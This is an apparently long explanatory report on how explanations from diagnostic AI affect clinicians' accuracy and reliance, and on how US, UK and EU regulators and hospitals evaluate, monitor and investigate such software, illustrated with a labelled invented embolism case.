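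Clinicians' stated distrust of AI is also a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) cite 2021 research on clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Surveys are still useful for finding out whether clinicians can read a display or would be willing to use it.

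### What an explanation adds to the AI's suggestion

In one of the better studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. On their own, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction. The heatmap added 0.8 points, or about 7 of the 875 readings, which could easily be chance. Practice may also have contributed, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence. When the heatmap led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

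Explanations may have even less effect in a busy hospital. In another of the reviewed studies, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while interpreting real patients' chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. A different study with real patients, at three centres, found a significant improvement, so the emergency department result doesn't hold everywhere.

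The most favourable evidence for explanations comes from a trial of annotated brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

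*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. It included 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with such advice.

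This figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it combines the effect of the advice with that of the annotations. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether annotations made bad advice more convincing. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds on average, a difference that may be due to chance.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice does more harm than following wrong advice. This is partly because correct suggestions outnumber wrong ones. If 40 suggestions are correct and 10 are wrong, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct ones makes four mistakes, while a reader who accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes three. The comparison would change if the AI were less accurate or if one of the two errors did more harm to patients.

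The sleep-medicine study by Kraft and colleagues also found a benefit, but only eight people took part, all professional scorers. They marked arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. They worked either alone, with an AI that only marked events, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence, its decision threshold, and the signals that contributed most to each detection. When they had the AI's help, it was available either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their own work.

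When scorers used the AI as a later check, their median performance was about 30% better with the transparent AI than with the AI without explanations. Most scorers still preferred to have help from the start because it was faster than checking afterwards. The transparent version also displayed its confidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. The researchers also found that scorers did better with AI than alone, but they measured this against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows its advice.

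### When the AI is wrong

Explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model in a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 clinicians judged patients with acute respiratory failure. The trial is the best-known test of an assumption common among people who call for explanations, that clinicians will use them to catch errors.

Other experiments had similar results. In a study of 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study separately from their 51 studies because its researchers designed the explanations by hand. That limits what it shows about how well a particular method works, but the result suggests that better software alone wouldn't solve the problem. In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time across all the kinds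 of explanation they saw, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong.

More detailed explanations can make decisions less accurate. In a breast-cancer study, accuracy fell as the display went from a simple AI result to confidence scores and maps of the tumour. This was apparently the ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, which used a fixed order of displays.

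In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, about five of them medical students and the rest physicians. They rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, including heatmaps, boxes around the suspected disease, written reports and chatbots, and judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind. Across all eight kinds, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

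Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, and participants rated them as harder to understand than no explanation (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5). The highest-rated format was a box combined with a written report, at 4.18, but even then 32% of participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The survey doesn't show how many of these mistakes participants would have made without AI. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the error rates don't apply to normal use.

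Explanations can also affect how readily clinicians accept advice, without the clinicians noticing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Kraft and colleagues summarise what is evidently the same experiment, by Prinster and colleagues. It tested "local" explanations, which pointed to features of the patient's own image, against "global" explanations, which compared that image with typical earlier cases.

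Radiologists who received the local explanations were more accurate and more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, and were largely unaware of the influence. When the AI is right most of the time, accepting more of its advice raises overall accuracy, but it also makes radiologists more likely to follow advice that is wrong. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of explanation therefore needs to know how accurate radiologists were when the AI was wrong, as well as their average accuracy.

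### Which kinds of explanation helped

Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 tested heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input. Clinicians often liked these explanations, but in the more rigorous studies they rarely improved diagnosis. For example, sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with a coloured map than with the AI's prediction alone. Exceptions included a study in which the map's level of detail and colouring affected accuracy, so a poor result for one heatmap doesn't rule out that another design could help.

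The review found the most consistently positive results for explanations based on examples, such as similar cases and counterfactuals. In its largest study of this kind, with 118 participants, counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another kind of heatmap on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the ratings do not show whether diagnoses improved. The evidence on diagnosis comes from much smaller studies. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

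Explanations in terms of clinical signs also look promising. In the largest test, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used AI for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. They rated explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality as useful in about three quarters of cases. This result is also only a rating, but it comes from work with real patients.

Three studies of prostate scans are easier to compare because all involved radiologists looking for the same disease. In two, with ten radiologists each, heatmap-type explanations did not improve tumour detection, and the radiologists complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive explanation based on clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. Because the third study was so small and the studies also differed in design, the two types of explanation still need to be compared directly.

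### Prompting a check or lending credibility

An explanation can improve a decision by showing the clinician what to check. An annotation on a brain scan marks a small area where she can look for blood herself. If she sees blood, she has her own evidence for the diagnosis, and if she sees a calcium deposit, she can reject the AI's suggestion. This may be why annotations helped most on difficult scans with a bleed. They are less useful when the AI has missed a bleed, because there is no mark on the scan to check.

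An explanation can also make a suggestion look more credible just by being there. A clinician may take a coloured patch over the lung as a sign that the software is competent, without asking what the patch means. In a study of six clinicians covered in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations based on prototypes and clinical features raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

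Researchers can distinguish these effects by looking at right and wrong suggestions separately. If explanations lead clinicians to check the AI's suggestions, clinicians should accept fewer wrong ones without rejecting more right ones. If explanations only make the suggestions seem more credible, clinicians will accept more of both.

Whether people check an AI's answer probably depends on how much work it takes. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex. A heatmap over half a lung saves a radiologist little work, since she still has to decide whether that half is diseased. If the explanation is instead that the top of the left lung has collapsed, she can check it in a few seconds.

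An explanation that is easy to check only helps if the clinician checks it. In one of Wagner and Schlippe's examples, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), but the report explaining it mentions only a small pneumothorax (air outside the lung) and describes the lungs as otherwise clear. A doctor who checks the report against the diagnosis will notice that it doesn't support it, but one who doesn't check may be reassured simply because there is a report.

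Explanations can also put clinicians off a good model. If a correct estimate comes with a comparison that makes no sense to the clinician, she may reject the estimate too.

### Why clinicians respond differently

All of these effects may have occurred in an Oxford study of only ten people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate a foetus's age from ultrasound images of its head. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with the model's estimate, then with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation compared regions of the image with similar regions in training images of foetuses of known age.

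The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant. A more sensitive calculation, using the published changes for each participant, gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study can't rule out a useful average benefit. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed to the improvements.

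Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The table shows four of the ten. A participant counted as agreeing with the model if their estimate fell within the range of about two weeks that the model gave.

| Change in average error with explanations | Agreement with the model before and after explanations | The participant's view of the explanations |
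|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49%, then 98% | They showed where the model was looking and increased trust |
| 7.1 days better | 29%, then 37% | They suggested where to look but were sometimes completely wrong |
| 0.4 days worse | 100%, then 100% | Proof that the model is accurate would be explanation enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97%, then 69% | They removed any interest in the model's estimates |

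The first participant probably improved by following the model almost all the time, and the last got worse after turning away from it. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, much lower than the participants' own, so an explanation in this study could help just by persuading someone to follow the model. If the model had been less accurate than the clinicians, the same persuasion would have done harm.

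Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether people relied on the model at the right times. Suppose a foetus is 20 weeks old, a sonographer estimates 24 weeks and the model estimates 22. If she changes her estimate to 23 weeks, she has moved halfway towards the model. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

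Here it is (24 − 23) / (24 − 22) = 0.5. Her reliance counts as appropriate because the model was closer to the truth than she was. If she had stayed at 24, she would have relied on the model too little, and if she had moved towards a model that was further from the truth, she would have relied on it too much. This definition works for estimates on a scale, which have no clear line between right and wrong answers.

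With explanations, the average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Participants became slightly more confident in their estimates, but they didn't trust the model more. By the end of the study, their comfort with the idea of using such software in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

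Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But they gave this opinion after the last stage, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide in advance who should see explanations. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. With ten people, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

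Larger studies have also found that clinicians vary in how they respond to AI. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI assistance made some radiologists better and others worse. According to Nicolson and colleagues, research by Yu and colleagues found no factor, including years of experience, that clearly predicted who would benefit. Both findings concern AI predictions without explanations.

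Familiarity with the task seems to matter more than years on the job. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Correct advice with annotations helped the internal and emergency physicians, who don't read X-rays for a living, but didn't significantly help the radiologists. The radiologists were already right about most of the cases, so they had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six cases per person.

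Less experienced doctors have more room to improve, but they also find wrong advice harder to recognise. To reject an annotation on a harmless shadow, a doctor has to know what harmless shadows look like. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a study of skin diseases in which non-experts deferred to a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. A junior doctor is somewhere between these groups. She may gain the most from explanations when the model is right and lose the most when it is wrong, so researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately at each level of expertise.

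### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but this doesn't guarantee that they will use the advice well. The 46 physicians who judged answers with citations had all answered alone first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

*Calibrating Reliance* tested the same sequence with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. Accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, and people relied on the AI appropriately in well under half of the cases that the measure covers. They ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Clinicians may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given, but the study can't show this because it had no group that saw the AI's advice first. Recording one's own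 view first is probably worth the small effort, mainly as protection against wrong advice.

The sleep study supports a version of this remedy in which clinicians finish their own work and then use a transparent AI to check it. The check takes extra time, so a hospital could limit it to cases where a missed finding would be serious or where the clinician and the AI disagree.

Prompting clinicians to consider contrary evidence has had the best results so far in reducing over-reliance, but the studies are very small. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies in which explanations clearly made clinicians safer, and both used displays designed for this purpose. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, as in a court. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability better than when they saw a single prediction. The other was the study of 16 clinicians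 who saw similar cases and had to draw their own conclusions, which helped specialists in particular.

Research outside medicine suggests why this might work. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to wrong AI suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. A display for the breathless patient with suspected pneumonia could show the shadow on the X-ray next to her normal temperature and swollen ankles, and prompt the clinician to consider which diagnosis explains all three. The argument against the suggested diagnosis has to be a serious one, because if the software always adds a weak objection, clinicians will learn to ignore it.

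Hospitals could also tell clinicians when a model is known to fail. A warning that the model often mistakes calcium deposits for blood is more useful than a heatmap that leaves the radiologist to work this out from one scan. The evidence that such warnings help is indirect. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which information about a model's accuracy changed how much people relied on it, but this is an improvement only if people rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Warnings also cover only the failures that people have already found.

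Training clinicians to use explanations is often recommended, but little evidence supports it. Participants in the Oxford study received written instructions and videos on how to read the explanations, and several still found them confusing or unhelpful. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them how to use the explanations in their estimates, so more specific training might work better. None of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues followed clinicians for long enough to show whether they learn when to trust a model or eventually stop reading its explanations.

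The choice of examples used to train clinicians probably matters. Before the aneurysm study, the researchers showed readers five cases in which the AI had correctly found an aneurysm, partly to build trust in the tool. That suits an experiment on automation bias, but a hospital that trained its staff this way would teach them to accept the AI's findings. Hospitals should also show staff cases in which the model was confidently wrong, along with its explanations, and then test them on new cases of both kinds.

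## What regulators ask for and what explanations can show them

Regulators usually decide whether a maker may sell diagnostic software, and on what terms, before a hospital decides how to use the software's explanations. They determine whether the software is a medical device, what evidence the maker must submit, what the maker must tell users, and what needs monitoring after release. Explanations have a different role in each decision.

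### Is the software a medical device?

In the United States, a good explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and the makers of such software don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, describes how the agency interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

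1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

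The FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information for the last criterion, independent review, though they may use other approaches. The table applies these recommendations to hypothetical software that suggests a pneumonia diagnosis from symptoms and blood tests.

| What the FDA recommends | Example | What a ranking of factors would supply |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, intended users and intended patients | For family doctors, for adults who don't need urgent care | Nothing |
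| The required inputs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be | A temperature taken in the past 12 hours | The names of some inputs |
| A plain description of the method, the data and the validation results | Trained at six hospitals, with test results by age and sex | Nothing |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | No white-cell count on record | The known factors that moved the result |

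Most of this is information about the model and its testing, which a heatmap or a feature ranking doesn't provide. One of the FDA's own examples is software that uses a patient's record and the radiologist's findings to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. According to the FDA, it fails the independent-review criterion because the doctor can't tell what information it takes from the record and has no details of the data, such as the mix of sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. The FDA also objects that the doctor doesn't learn which variables most influenced the recommendation, which a feature ranking could show.

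A feature ranking would fix only the last of these problems. The FDA also doesn't ask for evidence that a ranking is faithful, so a reader who checks only that a ranking is there might accept a plausible list of variables that the model hardly used.

Software that analyses medical images remains a device however well it explains its results, so adding a heatmap does not exempt it. The exemption depends on the type of input. Software may qualify if it works from a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion or a single blood-glucose result, but not if it analyses the mammogram itself or a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

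Software for urgent decisions also fails the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review, and the FDA says automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Either policy could apply to the heart-attack network in the worked audit, because its outcome doesn't specify a period.

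The exemption makes the clinician responsible for checks that the FDA would otherwise oversee, but the criterion requires only that she be able to review the recommendation. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed a biased model even when they could see explanations of it. This is only indirect evidence against the FDA's approach, because the trial didn't test the fuller information on data and validation that the agency recommends. Still, the FDA suggests usability testing only in some cases, and a maker can claim the exemption without showing that clinicians reject wrong recommendations.

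In the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the explanations it gives can make it seem more like one. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products that the agency and their developers used to test how current rules apply to AI. One was Numan's wellness and weight-loss assistant. Workshop participants accepted general diet advice as wellness support, but were more inclined to see the assistant as a medical device when it explained a person's own blood results. The US exemption from medical device rules wouldn't cover such a product, because it applies only to software for health professionals.

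Participants also couldn't agree on what counts as a diagnosis in ordinary language. "You appear to have iron-deficiency anaemia" sounds more like a diagnosis than "your haemoglobin is low", but both may lead the reader to do the same thing. Adding a disclaimer doesn't settle the question. TORTUS, a product that writes up consultations, showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes with its safeguards off.

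### What the maker must submit

If the software is a medical device, the regulator wants evidence that it is safe and works as intended. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on submissions for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that makers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan for monitoring. It also suggests a model card, a short summary of how the developers built and tested the model. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued principles in 2024 that list the model's logic among the things to communicate, but only when it is available. Neither document requires a heatmap or feature ranking for clearance.

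The UK doesn't rule out opaque models either. The MHRA cites BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard on the risks of machine learning in medical devices. The standard recommends that explanations include the weight of each factor where possible. If a model is too opaque for a full explanation, the maker should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

The MHRA discussed the standard at its explainability workshop in March 2025, with experts from the health service, industry, universities and government. The agency says the findings are not formal policy. Participants wanted separate criteria for developers, regulators, clinicians and patients, and a standard template for explainability statements (written accounts of how a system reaches its decisions). They considered OncoFlow, software that extracts facts from a cancer patient's record and matches them to treatments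 in guidelines and trials. Its developers supply charts, a sequence of reasoning steps and a written statement. Participants worried that too much detail would overwhelm clinicians and too little would encourage blind trust, so they favoured a short summary with more detail on request.

The workshop was less helpful on how to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Participants noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining. They proposed comparing several methods and checking whether clinicians find the results plausible, but an explanation can pass both checks and still be unfaithful. A regulator who receives a SHAP chart would learn more from a repeat run and a deletion test.

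The Phase 2 report offers a better model for a submission. PANProfiler Colorectal analyses tissue slides from patients with suspected bowel cancer, and its developer supplied measurements of tissue and tumour composition with the results. The MHRA considers this more verifiable than a heatmap alone. For example, if the software reports that tumour makes up 40% of the tissue, a pathologist can check this by measuring the same slide. But a correct measurement doesn't prove that the result depended on it. To show that, the developer would have to change the tumour content of the image and see whether the result changed.

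Agreement with clinicians can also be the wrong standard. Octopath, another product in the programme, detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue slides than pathologists did. If the regulator treated the pathologists' counts as correct, the extra cells would all count as false alarms. Molecular staining, a laboratory test that doesn't depend on either count, suggested that many of them were real. An explanation showing which cells the software marked would help a pathologist recheck them, but only independent evidence such as the staining can show which count was right.

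### What a global explanation adds to performance results

Regulators in the heart-attack study valued global explanations most. A global explanation is useful for approval only if it adds information beyond the test results for different patient groups and hospitals.

| Patients | Number | Melanomas found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Dark skin | 100 | 70 | 70% |
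| All | 1,000 | 898 | 90% |

Like the overall figure, an overall explanation can hide the gap between the groups. Suppose that hiding the lesion's pigment pattern lowers sensitivity by 5 percentage points for patients with light skin and makes no difference for those with dark skin. Across all patients, sensitivity falls by 4.5 points. A reviewer who sees only that figure will conclude that the classifier relies on a recognised sign of melanoma, and won't suspect that the sign has no effect in one group. Separate explanations for each group would reveal this, but each group's sensitivity is still needed to show how many melanomas the classifier misses.

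A global explanation is more useful when there are too few patients for a reliable subgroup result. If the maker had tested only 10 patients with dark skin and melanoma and detected 7 of the melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 40% to 89%. The regulator couldn't tell from so wide an interval whether there was a problem. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, darker surrounding skin in altered images shifted all five classifiers' predictions. A finding like that would justify asking the maker to test more patients with dark skin before approval.

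Explanations can also help a regulator decide which comparisons to request. If they show that a model relies on the markers on X-rays, the regulator should ask for results from hospitals that use different markers. Explanations can expose a fault that even tests at every site would miss, such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

A regulator can't use an explanation to confirm that a fault is gone. When discussing DeepX AI, a tool that helps decide which skin lesions need attention first, participants in the Airlock programme considered how to correct poor performance on under-represented skin tones. British data on these patients are limited, so they discussed using foreign or synthetic data. They also asked how to make sure that improving results for one group wouldn't worsen them for another. A new feature ranking can't show this, so the maker has to test the revised model on patients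 from each group.

An explanation also does not show that patients benefit from the software. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
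| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and they often excluded vulnerable patients. Lunde attributes the gap partly to financial incentives and partly to the FDA's practice of clearing devices because they resemble earlier ones.

These figures don't show that the other 1,354 devices are inaccurate. Makers can submit test results to the FDA without publishing them, and the search can miss a trial listed in another registry or under a different product name. For some devices, such as those that sharpen images, any effect on deaths would also be very hard to measure.

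The review weakens the comparison between unexplained AI and drugs with unknown mechanisms, because very few AI devices have comparable trial evidence. Explanations can't substitute for this evidence. A model may rely on the right signs and detect a disease accurately, yet patients may fare no better if doctors ignore the result or earlier treatment makes no difference.

### What the maker must tell users

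The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what makers must tell users. Under the EU's medical device rules, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess most diagnostic software before it is sold. AI that needs this assessment counts as high-risk under the Act and has to meet both sets of requirements. The maker can cover both in one assessment and one set of technical documents.

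Article 13 requires high-risk AI to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". On this wording, the Act doesn't require a heatmap or any other specific kind of explanation. A maker could comply without one if the hospital could interpret the results properly, for example from calibrated probabilities and a clear account of the model's limits.

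Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid, but showing clinicians an explanation is weak evidence that oversight works, since they may still follow wrong suggestions. A manufacturer would have stronger evidence if it tested clinicians on a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and reported how many of the incorrect ones they rejected.

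These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that amendments had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules, so that Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it directly.

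In the US, providing information about inputs, data and limits can help some software avoid device regulation, while in the EU, makers of regulated devices will have to provide similar information. A ranking of factors is not a substitute for this information under either approach.

### What regulators watch after release

A device's performance can change after approval, even if its maker doesn't change the model. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week. Its developer attributed this to changes in the patients. The MHRA points out that British monitoring rules are based on distinct events, such as an injury that someone can report, while AI performance may decline gradually. The agency wants makers to decide before release what they will monitor and how large a change would matter to patients.

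Explanations can help find out why a model's performance has declined. Suppose a hospital recalculates the overall importance ranking of its model's inputs every three months, and creatinine drops from second place to last. The laboratory may have changed its units, or a software update may have left the field blank. But the ranking can stay the same while results get worse, for example when precision falls because fewer of the patients are ill. The hospital would find that problem only by comparing the model's predictions with final diagnoses.

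Makers also want to update their models without a full reassessment each time. A predetermined change control plan lets a regulator or approved body agree in advance which changes are allowed and what tests each must pass. Draft British regulations published in 2026 provide for such plans, but not for devices in the lowest risk class or for most laboratory tests. The plan should require new explanations and faithfulness tests after retraining, because the old ones apply to a model that is no longer in use.

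Some important changes don't alter the model. DeepX explored whether a plan could gradually reduce the number of AI results a clinician has to confirm, which would mean more patients depend on the model being right. The MHRA concludes that the technical type of a change doesn't determine how much it matters for safety.

Clinicians may also check less carefully without deciding to. In real use, TORTUS had a precision of 0.989, or about one error in 90 items. Someone who finds nothing wrong in dozens of items will probably read the next one less closely. Phase 2 participants suggested tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. These are indirect signs, since a short review may mean the case was easy. For diagnostic software, a hospital could also periodically test clinicians on simulated patients, some with wrong AI results and convincing explanations, and record how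 many errors they catch.

The Phase 2 report's recommendations are for the MHRA, makers and approved bodies to consider. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in 2025, advises on wider reform. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the Commission's recommendations of 10 September. New models would start with a limited authorisation under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they performed well in practice. Monitoring would continue throughout a device's life, the public could search for safety information about each device, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

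Staged authorisation would address the shortage of evidence more directly than requiring explanations, because a model would have to perform well in real-world use before it could be used more widely. It would help most if the early stage also measured patient outcomes and how clinicians respond to wrong results. Otherwise, a model could advance based on accuracy alone.

The Commission also wants to close a gap in how devices enter the market. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that manufacturers themselves place many AI devices in Class I, the lowest risk class. Phase 2 participants noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a Class I device before it is sold. A regulator may therefore never see the explanations these devices give, even very good ones.

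The public appears to care more about accuracy than the physicians in the 1981 survey did, though the comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions. Accuracy was the top priority for the 78 people in workshops held for the Commission, who also regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The government has not yet published its formal response to the Commission, and makers don't have to follow the recommendations until ministers or the MHRA act on them.

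## Records, investigation and responsibility after a wrong diagnosis

After a wrong diagnosis, investigators need to know what data the software received, what it displayed and what the clinician did next. If nobody recorded this information at the time, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay with the clinician, the hospital or the software manufacturer.

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department breathless, nine days after a knee operation at another hospital. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism and plans a scan. She opens the hospital's risk software, which puts his risk of embolism at 2%, below the hospital's 5% threshold for scanning. The explanation lists a normal heart rate, a normal oxygen level and no recent surgery. She cancels the scan and treats him for a chest infection. Two days later he collapses, and a scan shows a large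 embolism.

### What the hospital needs to have stored

| Record | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, scanning threshold 5% |
| Inputs as the model received them | Includes "recent surgery: no" and "waiting area: minor illness" |
| Output and confidence | Risk of embolism 2%, no warning |
| Explanation as displayed | A copy of the screen with the three factors |
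| Doctor's view before the result | Possible embolism, scan planned |
| Doctor's view after the result | Chest infection, scan cancelled |
| Reason for following or overriding the software | "Low risk on calculator" |

Software can save the first four automatically. The doctor has to enter the other three before anyone knows the outcome, because hindsight will affect any reason she writes after the collapse.

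With these records, investigators can check each possible cause of the error.

| Possible cause | Record to examine | Finding that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Stored inputs, compared with the patient's notes | The surgery field was blank, and the software read it as "no" |
| Unfamiliar patient | Stored inputs, compared with the maker's description of the training data | He takes a drug that slows the heart, and the training data included nobody on it |
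| Shortcut | The saved model version, for new tests | Changing only the waiting area raises his risk from 2% to 8% |
| Poor calibration | Earlier outputs and final diagnoses | Of 400 patients with results near 2%, 24 had an embolism (6%) |
| Over-reliance | The doctor's views before and after, and her reason | She cancelled the scan because of the score and gave no clinical reason |
| Missing warning | The copy of the screen and the maker's instructions | Neither mentioned that a blank field counts as "no" |

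A wrong diagnosis can have several causes at once. Suppose investigators enter the knee operation, rerun the saved model and get a risk of 20%. Correcting either the surgery field or the effect of the waiting area would then have put the patient above the scanning threshold. The new runs show only what the software would have displayed. The best evidence of what the doctor would have done is her first note, which shows that she had already planned a scan.

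One case can't show that a doctor relies on the software too much, because good doctors also change their minds when they get new evidence. The hospital would have to look across many patients at how often she gives up a correct diagnosis to follow the software.

### Why a recomputed explanation may differ

Investigators who have no copy of the screen may try to regenerate the explanation. Methods that use random samples can give a different list each time, and the maker may have updated the model. Someone may also have corrected the patient's record. If the record now includes the knee operation, surgery will appear at the top of the new explanation, and the doctor will seem to have ignored a warning that she never saw.

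The explanation can change even if the patient's data and the model stay the same. In a model that adds up weighted factors, a factor's Shapley value is

weight × (patient's value − average value in the comparison group)

Suppose each year of age adds 0.04 to the log odds of an embolism. If the comparison patients are 48 on average, the 68-year-old's age contributes 0.04 × 20 = 0.80. If the maker later switches to a comparison group with an average age of 66, age contributes only 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. Age could top the first list and be missing from the second, although both lists are correct for their comparison groups.

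The hospital needs a copy of the screen to establish what the doctor knew. It also needs the saved model, with its settings and comparison data, to test whether the displayed explanation was faithful. If the software runs on the maker's computers, the hospital's contract should require the maker to keep old versions.

### From one error to a recurring fault

A single missed embolism may be the kind of error that any model makes. To find a recurring fault, the hospital has to pool its cases, including those the software got right. In the invented hospital, investigators could divide the 400 patients with results near 2% into those whose surgery field was blank and those whose surgery field was filled in.

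| Surgery field | Patients | Had an embolism | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in | 300 | 8 | 2.7% |
| Blank | 100 | 16 | 16% |
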